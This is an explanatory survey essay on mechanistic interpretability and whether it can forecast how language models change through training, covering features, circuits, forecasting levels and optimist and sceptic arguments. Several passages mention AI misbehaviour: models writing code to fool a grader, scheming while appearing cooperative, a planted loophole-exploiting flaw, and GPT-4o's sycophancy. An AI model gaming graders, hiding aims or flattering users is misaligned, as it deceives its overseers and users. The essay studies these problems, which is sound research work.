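# Whether AI systems can be understood well enough to predict how they will evolve

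## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers set up a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing the program's rules themselves. The resulting program can translate, write software or prove theorems by methods that its developers cannot describe in detail. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Most work in the field examines how a single finished model does what it does. The harder question here is whether such study can keep pace with models that become more capable every few months, and whether it could let people forecast new abilities and behaviours before they appear.

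### How a language model comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. The layers compute with a large set of stored numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the output. Training runs the model on a stretch of real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. The average error is called the loss. Over trillions of tokens the loss falls, and the model learns grammar, facts and ways of solving problems because these help it predict the next token.

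*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such history from beginning to end. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built Olmo 3 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The first large run, called pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and similar sources. The next stage used another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a third used 50 or 100 billion more to prepare the model for long documents. For the larger model, all this took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 specialised chips. The result was a base model, which continues text competently but has had little practice as an assistant.

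Further training means any training after that first large run. For Olmo 3 it had three main steps and took about nine days. In supervised fine-tuning the model learned to imitate example answers. In preference tuning it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning it attempted problems, and training strengthened whatever had led to answers that scored well. The institute produced two versions from one base model, one that writes out long reasoning before answering and one that answers directly, so what the base model became depended on the choice of further training.

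A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one moment of its training. The institute released every checkpoint of Olmo 3 together with the data, so outsiders can examine the network when it was half trained, which they can't do when a developer publishes only the final weights. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights. The same recipe with a different seed produces a sister model, which may behave much the same although its weights are entirely different.

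Anyone can download Olmo 3 and print its 32 billion weights, but the printout would explain almost nothing, because each number matters only through its part in calculations that involve billions of others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likewise wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that these systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. A gardener chooses the species, the water, the light and the trellis, which roughly determine where a plant will grow but not its exact shape. Amodei adds that people also understand economies, snowflakes and the development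 of the brain in principle but not in detail. Gardeners can predict a good deal without knowing what each cell is doing, so the comparison leaves open how much detail a forecast needs.

### Activations, features and circuits

The weights stay the same from one input to the next. What changes are the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from an input to an output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token carries a running list of activations, *h*, and every layer adds to it in two steps:

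*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step transforms what is already there, using simple units called neurons. Since each step only adds, the list at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added to it so far, so researchers can examine what each component contributed.

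Researchers can understand only a few of a network's neurons by finding out what each one responds to, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. They therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that stands for something, such as a city or a tone of voice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sets two conditions for a feature. The strength of the pattern must predict whether the concept is present, and changing its strength must change the model's behaviour to match. Anthropic demonstrated the second condition when it turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

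The leading explanation for why a network spreads its features over many neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. As a toy example, suppose a network has two numbers per token in which to record three concepts. Each concept can be represented by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a page, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. The network records a concept by adding its arrow, and reads it back by measuring how far the resulting point lies along that arrow. With one concept present, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, and a rule that ignores negative readings removes the error. With two concepts present, each of them reads 0.5, which is weaker but still correct. With all three present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Overlapping therefore causes little error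 as long as few concepts occur together, which is usually true of real text. For example, a sentence about Dallas rarely also concerns chess openings and protein folding. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

If features do overlap in this way, some method has to pull them apart. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Write *h* for the activations at one place in the model, *D* for the dictionary of patterns and *z* for the list of strengths with which each pattern is present. In its standard form, training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over a large body of text:

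‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term measures how badly the chosen patterns rebuild the original activations. The right-hand term penalizes active features by adding up their strengths, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Training usually also fixes the length of every pattern at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the patterns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without using fewer features. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name. The name is an interpretation and can be wrong even when the pattern is real.

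Amodei reports that Anthropic used this method to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Explaining a model's behaviour requires knowing how its features interact as well as what they are. A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

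*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state and then its capital. To find out, the researchers built an imitation of the model in which 30 million features, found by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, replaced the MLP neurons. They then traced which features affected which others. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features activated features that push the model towards saying "Austin". The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

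A circuit traced in an imitation of a model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Then they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features found in a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The last test is the most persuasive because the model gave the specific wrong answer that the proposed circuit implied.

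Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases are successes, and that even in those the tracing captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Forecasting faces a further limit that better tools of the same kind would not remove. The Dallas circuit describes one network with one set of weights. It does not show when in training the "Texas" step formed, whether another month of training would leave it in place, or whether a model ten times the size would do the same thing.

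### Three meanings of "how a model will evolve"

People who ask how a model will evolve may mean any of three things, and forecasters have different evidence for each.

The question may be about what changes during one training run. The forecaster has the checkpoints saved so far, knows roughly what data is still to come, and wants to know what the network will be able to do at the end. A developer who could tell at one trillion tokens that an unwanted ability was developing would have time to change the data or stop the run. Such a forecast could use the network's internals directly, if a mechanism starts to form there before any behavioural test detects it.

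They may instead mean what further training does to a finished model. The forecaster can then examine the complete network and, often, the dataset that will change it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gives forecasters a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, and asks for the probability that the fine-tuned model will show that failure. Some forecasters are also told how often that failure followed fine-tuning in the training cases and how often the model already shows it, and are given two scores for how coherently and how broadly the dataset pushes towards misbehaviour. All of this information is available before fine-tuning starts.

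Testing the current model cannot replace such a forecast. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, reports a proof that a model can pass every safety test and still become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update. Two networks that give identical answers today may differ internally in ways that affect their behavior only after their weights change. The proof establishes only that this is possible, so experiments are needed to measure how often it happens with ordinary models and updates.

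Or they may mean the next, larger model. That model does not exist yet, so the forecaster has only smaller or older models and a plan, and whatever interpretability has found in the old networks must carry over to the new one. Forecasters can also use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's average error from its size, data and computing power. But knowing a model's average error is far from knowing what it can do. Besides being larger, the next model usually differs in how it is further trained and how long it reasons before it answers, and changes of these two kinds have produced much of the recent progress in language models.

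All three differ from predicting how a fixed model will respond to a new input, which is also called forecasting. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), for example, trained Behavior Forecasters for models that reason at length. A forecaster takes a single reasoning trace and predicts properties of the model's behaviour, such as how consistent its answers will be if it runs again. The trained forecasters did better than strong general-purpose readers of the same trace, so the trace held more information about future behaviour than those readers extracted. Because the model's weights stayed fixed, the researchers could get the right answers for training and testing by querying it as many times as they liked. For forecasts about a changed model, each answer requires a training run, which can take months for the largest models.

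Sharkey and colleagues accordingly list predicting behaviour in novel situations and predicting capabilities that arise during training or fine-tuning as separate open problems. Success at one carries over only partly to the other. A researcher who understood the Dallas circuit perfectly could predict the model's answers about Oakland or Miami, but after an update to the weights, the researcher would first have to check that the circuit was still there. Barez and colleagues make the same point about safety tests. When developers keep updating a model after release, the test results describe an earlier version of it.

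### Predicting, intervening and designing

How would anyone know that understanding of training was improving? Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper which argues that a science of AI must study the training process and not only its products, propose to judge by what people become able to do. They distinguish three levels:

- **Predicting training**: forecasting a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run ends and ideally before it begins.
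- **Intervening in training**: recognising that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it while it is still under way.
- **Designing training**: fixing the desired properties in advance and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them.

Each level requires everything the previous one did, and more. To intervene, a developer has to predict how the training run would otherwise go and know what would change its course. To design, they must also know which properties are stable enough to aim for, since some depend on the random seed. The levels also differ in value to a developer, since a good prediction saves the cost of a failed run, while a good design would prevent the unwanted behaviour from arising.

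Biderman and colleagues then caution that people can reach these levels without understanding anything. They can predict the next value by fitting a curve to past runs, with no idea what drives it, or find a training recipe that works by trying enough recipes. The paper compares this to the history of flight. The Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled tables that were good enough to build on, before there was a full theory of how wings work. In the paper's view, the ability to predict is a necessary but not sufficient sign of understanding.

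This is in slight tension with the definition that Sharkey and colleagues use, in which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the definition requires the prediction to come from knowledge of mechanisms, and a fitted curve contains none. The difference between a curve and an explanation matters in practice when conditions change. A curve only extends the past, so we can't tell from it when a new mechanism will make the past a poor guide. From an explanation, we can at least learn what would have to stay the same for the forecast to hold.

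Any claim that interpretability helps people predict how models will evolve needs a comparison with the best forecast that someone could make without looking inside the model. A quantity measured inside a network may predict an ability well, but if a curve through ordinary test scores predicts it equally well, the internal measurement has added nothing to the forecast.

### Retrospective and prospective forecasts

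The timing of a forecast also matters. Researchers fit a retrospective forecast after the outcome is known and state a prospective forecast before it is known. Biderman and colleagues give a classic prospective example from biology. In 1862 Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a spur almost 30 centimetres long, and he predicted that a moth with a tongue of that length must exist there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

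Retrospective studies of training usually begin with a trained model that has acquired some ability. Researchers analyse the finished network to identify the mechanism responsible. They use that mechanism to derive a progress measure, a quantity computed from the model's internals that tracks the mechanism while it is still forming. They then compute the measure on the saved checkpoints and find that it began to rise before the ability showed up in tests. This is real evidence that a network's internals can change before its behaviour does. It is weaker evidence that anybody could have used the change as a warning, because the researchers knew which ability to look for and had already identified the completed mechanism when they chose what to measure. Such studies also do not usually count false alarms, the cases in which a similar quantity rose in some other run and no new ability followed.

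A prospective forecast has none of these advantages, and it can fail in public. Biderman and colleagues give an example from research on memorisation, models' tendency to reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Before running the experiment, the Pythia researchers, who had built a family of models released with their checkpoints, predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it met late in training. The first results suggested that the order made no difference, but later studies with better methods found that the prediction had been right. Because the prediction was already on record, hindsight cannot explain either its early failure or its later success.

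Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations that a change inside a network leads to a change in its behaviour are retrospective, and that early-warning signals need prospective tests before anyone can rely on them. Many studies fall between retrospective and prospective. Researchers fit a method on some completed training runs and test it on others they had set aside. This guards against a method that has only memorised its examples, and it is much quicker than waiting for new models. But the runs set aside often come from the same family of models and the same training recipe, in which case a good score shows only that the method works on similar runs. A developer about to train a larger or differently made model also needs to know whether the method will work on that model.

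## The case that understanding can catch up

Researchers who expect interpretability to catch up with AI argue that its tools have improved quickly and that neural networks are in several ways easier to study than anything in biology. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI have both made this case at length, though they differ on how complete the understanding has to be.

### Amodei: opacity, progress and partial success

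Amodei starts from the fact that nobody wrote a language model's rules by hand. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He concludes that developers cannot meaningfully predict unintended harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. Testing a model from the outside is especially unreliable for detecting deception. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may yield some information but is no basis for trust.

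People predict a great deal about things they cannot see into, including each other, and a developer can learn much about a model by running it on similar inputs. Amodei's conclusion therefore follows only if looking inside a model improves on such predictions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. An automated pipeline searched a model's answers for unexpected behaviour, such as an odd coding mistake, then edited the prompt and ran the model again to see whether the behaviour changed. This produced thousands of questions about the effects of such edits, with measured answers. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to predict the answers, either from the transcript alone or with the help of a tool that reads the other model's activations. None of the three tools tested, which included a sparse autoencoder, improved on the transcript alone. The result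 held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both, and the tools' output almost never stated whether one caused the other.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these behaviours were simple, and that anyone could have checked the answers by rerunning the model. Anthropic mainly uses such tools where no such check is available, for instance when a model has written code to fool a grader. Behaviour of that kind may leave clearer traces in the activations. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues do not find the result encouraging for harder cases. For now, the claim that seeing inside a model improves predictions of its behaviour rests on the hope that the tools will improve, or that the current ones will work better on other behaviours.

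Amodei is optimistic mostly because of past progress. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found single neurons in image models that detected cars or wheels, and worked out that the car detector looked for wheels below the car. Superposition then held up work on language models until researchers began using sparse autoencoders. By April 2025, Anthropic could find millions of features and trace circuits such as the Dallas one in its commercial models, neither of which, Amodei writes, it could do a year earlier. He also describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The features and circuits are solid evidence that the methods work on commercial models, but the exercise is weaker evidence that the methods are needed,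 because Amodei doesn't say whether the teams that used the tools would have succeeded without them.

Amodei argues that interpretability need not be complete to be useful. He calls the race between interpretability and AI capability "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance in interpretability makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. His long-run aim is a kind of brain scan for models that would probably catch a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct the faults and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment. He warns them against training directly on the scan's results, because the scan would no longer be an independent check.

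This is persuasive for finding faults, but a partial map can't show that a model has none. By Amodei's rough figures, Anthropic had identified at most 3 per cent of a model's features, and a scan based on those could easily miss a tendency represented elsewhere. Forecasts also don't necessarily improve with each advance, because someone who knows half the parts of a mechanism may be no better at predicting its output than someone who knows none.

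Amodei's comparison with snowflakes suggests a way to think about how much detail a forecast needs. Snow crystals usually have six arms or sides because of how water molecules pack together in ice. Physicists also know roughly which shapes form at which temperatures: needles and columns at around −5 °C, and flat, branching stars at around −15 °C. Someone who knows the conditions in a cloud can therefore forecast the type of crystal, but not the side branches of a particular flake, which depend on small changes in the air it falls through.

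In a passage that appears in the essay *The limited upside of interpretability*, the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues treat a system's evolution as a computation, and count a model as predictive if it computes a future state before the system reaches it. Astronomers can do this for the Earth's position millions of years ahead. For AI, the question is which properties can be predicted this way, like the six arms of a snowflake, and which can't, like its side branches. An AI model's average error seems to resemble the arms, since scaling laws predict it without any knowledge of mechanisms. Whether a dangerous ability can be predicted too is an empirical question.

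### Gao: the case for complete understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) sets the higher goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao accepts that this may be impossible, but argues that the possible payoff justifies the attempt.

One of Gao's reasons comes from debugging. A programmer who looks for a bug by printing out a few values at a time learns little from each run and can build up a misleading picture. The same programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once after opening a debugger. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when outward behaviour cannot distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether or not a model is scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

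Gao's other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and he wants knowledge that will still apply to them. A developer who knows why a method suppressed some bad behaviour can tell which changes to the model would make the method fail. Without that knowledge, the developer cannot predict when it will fail. Gao compares suppressing behaviour without knowing why the method works to fixing broken software by switching settings until the fault disappears.

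Barez and colleagues summarise the ambitious position as the view that only full understanding can rule out hidden failures. Gao himself claims only that the better developers understand why a method works, the likelier it is to keep working, "or at least warn you before it fails". This is easier to defend, but it supports seeking more understanding, not complete understanding. The stronger claim has a logical basis, since proving that a network will never do something requires accounting for every part that might do it.

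A commenter on Gao's essay used the same logic to object to the goal, arguing that AI systems absorb much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of it. To answer even one specific question with certainty, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network changes the answer. Less certain answers are also hard to get in practice, because some components compensate when researchers disable others. The commenter still wanted the research to continue, and thought many of its directions were more likely than other approaches to carry over to very different systems.

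### What makes a circuit necessary and sufficient

Gao's reply to the charge of vagueness is that researchers can measure progress without a watertight definition of full understanding. One thing they can measure is how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour. A circuit is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when researchers disable everything else in the network. It is *necessary* if the behaviour fails when they disable the circuit and leave everything else running. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. If *M* is the model's performance on the behaviour, then:

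necessity = 1 − *M*(network without the circuit) / *M*(whole network)

sufficiency = *M*(circuit alone) / *M*(whole network)

Suppose a model scores 80 on a task where guessing scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 76, its sufficiency is 0.95. If the network scores 8 with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is 0.9. Researchers need both numbers because one can be high while the other is low. When a network has two separate routes to the same answer, each route is sufficient but neither is necessary. A component that only passes the text along may be necessary for almost every task but unable to perform any of them alone. The whole network trivially passes both tests, so the result is informative only when the circuit is small. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient together, and typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

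In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) came closer by changing the networks themselves. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

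In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in an early layer read the opening mark. One responds to any quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention step uses the signal from the "any quotation mark" neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the single-or-double signal to the end of the text, where it decides the answer.

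The circuit could do the task almost perfectly by itself. Performance collapsed across the tasks when the researchers disabled the circuits and left the rest of the network intact.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes in a task where the model had to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. The circuit detected each opening bracket, averaged that signal over all the text so far, and treated a high average as a sign of a list within a list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 100 tokens give 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Stray opening brackets in an earlier comment should make it mistake a flat list for a nested one. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and the model failed as expected. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability, so the weakness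 was not specific to sparse training. Scores on short lists would not have revealed the problem, so the forecast depended on knowing the mechanism. However, it concerned how a fixed model would handle new inputs, not how further training would change the model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights and found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones.

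Large models therefore have to be understood indirectly, if at all. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary, and OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), calls the approach "a very ambitious bet".

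### Tests that get stricter

Gao proposes that the field measure itself against two tests and keep making them stricter. The first is circuit faithfulness, or whether a circuit is truly necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He favours testing this with causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*. Any explanation of a circuit implies that some differences between activations do not matter. Where the explanation implies that a swap is harmless, researchers replace activations with ones the network computed on other inputs, then check whether the behaviour survives. For example, if only the type of opening quotation mark matters, the signal from one program should work just as well in any other program with the same opening mark. This test is harder to pass than one that freezes components at their average, because a frozen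 component only stops varying, while a real signal from the wrong input can push the network towards a wrong output. Gao acknowledges that his team's sparse circuits have passed only the easier test.

The other test measures feature quality. Researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, guess the activations from the explanations alone, and replace the real values in the model with those guesses. If the explanations are good, the model should work as well as before.

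Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran this test on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They first replaced the layer's MLP step with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. One language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature, and another used the explanations to guess how active each feature should be. When these guesses replaced the real activations of every feature, the model's loss rose to that of a version trained on only 10–15% of the data. Deleting the layer's output raised the loss about as much.

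The test is demanding because just 32 of the 32,768 features should be active on each token. For inactive features, the guesses were right only about 80% of the time, which means more than 6,500 false alarms per token. Even 99% accuracy would produce over 300. Paulo and Belrose corrected for this by rescaling the guesses, which removed many false alarms but also many correct detections. The model that made the guesses and the explanations were both modest, so better ones might well score higher.

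Gao acknowledges that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, so researchers have to work with weaker ones. One merit of his programme is that its failures are visible. It is an empirical bet that the scores will rise and keep rising as models get larger.

### Why a network should be easier than a brain

Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives reasons to think that neural networks will be easier to explain than brains, which have long resisted a full explanation. A neuroscientist can record only some of a brain's neurons, with noise, for a limited time. An interpretability researcher can record every neuron in a network on millions of inputs, and can repeat the experiment exactly because the neurons have not changed. Neuroscientists are still trying to map which neurons connect to which, and that map would not show how strong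 the connections are, whereas researchers can read the strength of every connection in a network from its weights. They can also switch off or edit any component, and different laboratories can study the same network.

Another advantage Olah mentions is that image networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture. The early visual part of one well-studied network therefore has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain. This advantage carries over less well to large language models, which nobody can study neuron by neuron in this way. Researchers also benefit less from being able to study the same model when a company keeps its weights private.

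Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, makes a similar comparison with biology. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so AI researchers should be at least as ambitious as biologists, who seem undaunted by a harder task. But even complete access to data does not guarantee understanding, because the tools for analysing it may be at fault. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that there is little evidence that her field's standard tools quickly find what matters in a neural circuit, and she proposes testing them on artificial networks. Potts also concedes that interpretability has no safety success story yet. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as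 the public knows, no analysis of its internals revealed the problem beforehand or helped fix it.

Researchers studying how AI models evolve have another advantage over biologists. A developer who has saved checkpoints can return to any of them, change the data and rerun training from there, whereas nobody can rerun a person's childhood. This takes little compute for small models but a lot for the largest ones. These advantages don't determine how fast the research will progress. Even *On optimism for interpretability*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire makes the case for its own field, leaves open whether the tools will arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use.

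Finally, optimists hope that researchers will not have to start again with every model. Networks trained on similar data for similar purposes may arrive at similar solutions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this idea, in which networks come to use the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find the evidence better for the weak form and fragile for the strong one. If only the weak form holds, forecasters could learn from an explanation of today's model what kind of computation to look for in its successor, but they would still have to locate it in the new weights.

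## The case that it cannot

Sceptics have four reasons to doubt that anyone will understand AI models well enough to predict how they will evolve. A large model may be too big to summarise, and its circuits may take too long to find. Some processes may have to run to the end before anyone can know their outcome. And much of what shapes the next model may lie outside the present one. Overcoming one of these obstacles would leave the others in place.

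### Too large to summarise

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that advanced AI models are probably too large to be explained in a form people can work with. The weights of such a model fill terabytes. An explanation should ideally fit in a person's short-term memory, which limits it to about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. It would therefore have to be roughly a billion times shorter than the model. If a text that short could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

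Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can describe a model much more briefly by picking out its main features, but they object that such a summary leaves out the unusual cases. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and that the risks often lie in those situations. A forecast based on the summary could therefore be right about ordinary inputs but useless for unusual ones.

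Simple counting supports the claim that a large model has no short complete description. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so at most 2^8,000 different texts have that length, while there are 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible terabyte files. Almost none of those files can be completely described in a kilobyte. Trained weights are not random, and engineers often store them in a quarter of the usual space with little loss of quality, but a kilobyte description of a terabyte model would have to be a billion times smaller than the model.

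A forecaster needs much less than a complete description. A 25-litre container of air at room temperature holds about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and nobody could list their positions. Yet the ideal gas law gives the pressure *P* from the amount of gas *n*, the temperature *T*, the volume *V* and a constant *R*:

*P* = *nRT* / *V*

For one mole of gas at 300 kelvin in 0.025 cubic metres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 8.314 × 300 / 0.025, or about 99,800 pascals, close to normal atmospheric pressure. The formula is short because it describes one property of the gas, and this does not mean that a gas with fewer molecules would behave the same way. Similarly, a scaling law can predict a model's average error but cannot replace the model.

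Hendrycks and Hiscott would agree with much of this, since they take their own examples from such sciences. Meteorologists do not trace single molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against explanations built up from neurons and circuits. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. They favour another way of looking inside a model, called representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change the model's behaviour.

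The gas law works because the behavior of a vast number of similar molecules averages out. It fails when a gas is about to turn into a liquid, the kind of sudden change people would most like to foresee. Scaling laws are similarly limited, because forecasts of particular abilities would need other variables.

Potts considers a general form of the argument, in which faithful explanations grow with the system until they are useless. Besides his comparison with biology, he replies that this may be true of current kinds of explanation and that researchers should look for better ones, which is more a hope than a refutation. He has a stronger answer to the sceptics' complaint that interpretability has produced almost nothing.

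Hendrycks and Hiscott support that complaint with a list of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, most recently sparse autoencoders. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when layers of the model were set to random values, so they could hardly have shown what the model had learned. In another case, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance.

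Potts answers with cases in which studying networks led to better ones. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus devised a way to trace a network's decisions back to its input, and used it to find a record-setting image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, attention components that continue a repeated pattern, helped researchers improve a family of language models that rivals transformers. Researchers who studied how transformers record word order found the limits of the early method and replaced it with ones that helped models handle very long texts. These findings improved how models are designed, but none of them predicted what a model would become. Potts writes that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the time when such tests start to fail.

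### Too slow to find

Even where a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which are also a component of transformers. They count any subset of a network's neurons, with the connections between them, as a possible circuit. A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets, far too many to try one by one. But a search can be easy even with that many candidates. For example, there are astronomically many ways to link a large set of towns by road, yet a simple method quickly finds the cheapest. To show that circuit discovery is hard, Adolfi and colleagues therefore had to show that no method could find circuits quickly.

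Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of problems that have a fast method. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, whether or not it can quickly find one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, NP-hard problems have no fast method.

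One of the proofs starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard: deciding whether a social network contains *k* people who are all friends with one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the social network into a neural network with four layers:

1. One input neuron, which activates every neuron in the next layer.
2. One neuron for each person.
3. One neuron for each friendship, which is active only if the neurons for both friends are active.
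4. One output neuron, which is active only if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 friendship neurons are active. That is the number of pairs among *k* people.

They then ask for a circuit of at most *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* + 2 neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. For *k* = 4 the limit is 12 neurons: six for friendships, four for people, one for the input and one for the output. The output requires six active friendships, which four people can supply only if they are all friends with each other. The circuit therefore exists exactly when the group of friends does, so a fast way to find small circuits would also solve the original problem quickly.

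Adolfi and colleagues obtained results for many of the tasks that interpretability researchers set themselves:

| Task | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that matches the network on a given input | No fast method (NP-complete) | P ≠ NP |
| Find a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input | No fast method, and probably harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) | P ≠ NP; for "harder still", NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ |
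| Find a few neurons whose removal changes the output on a given input | No fast method (NP-complete) | P ≠ NP |
| Find a few neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | No fast method (NP-hard) | P ≠ NP |
| Find a very small matching circuit in a network with few layers | Still hard (W[1]-hard) | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Find a circuit that matches on a given input and contains one neuron known to be essential to it | Fast method exists | None |
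| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast method exists | None |

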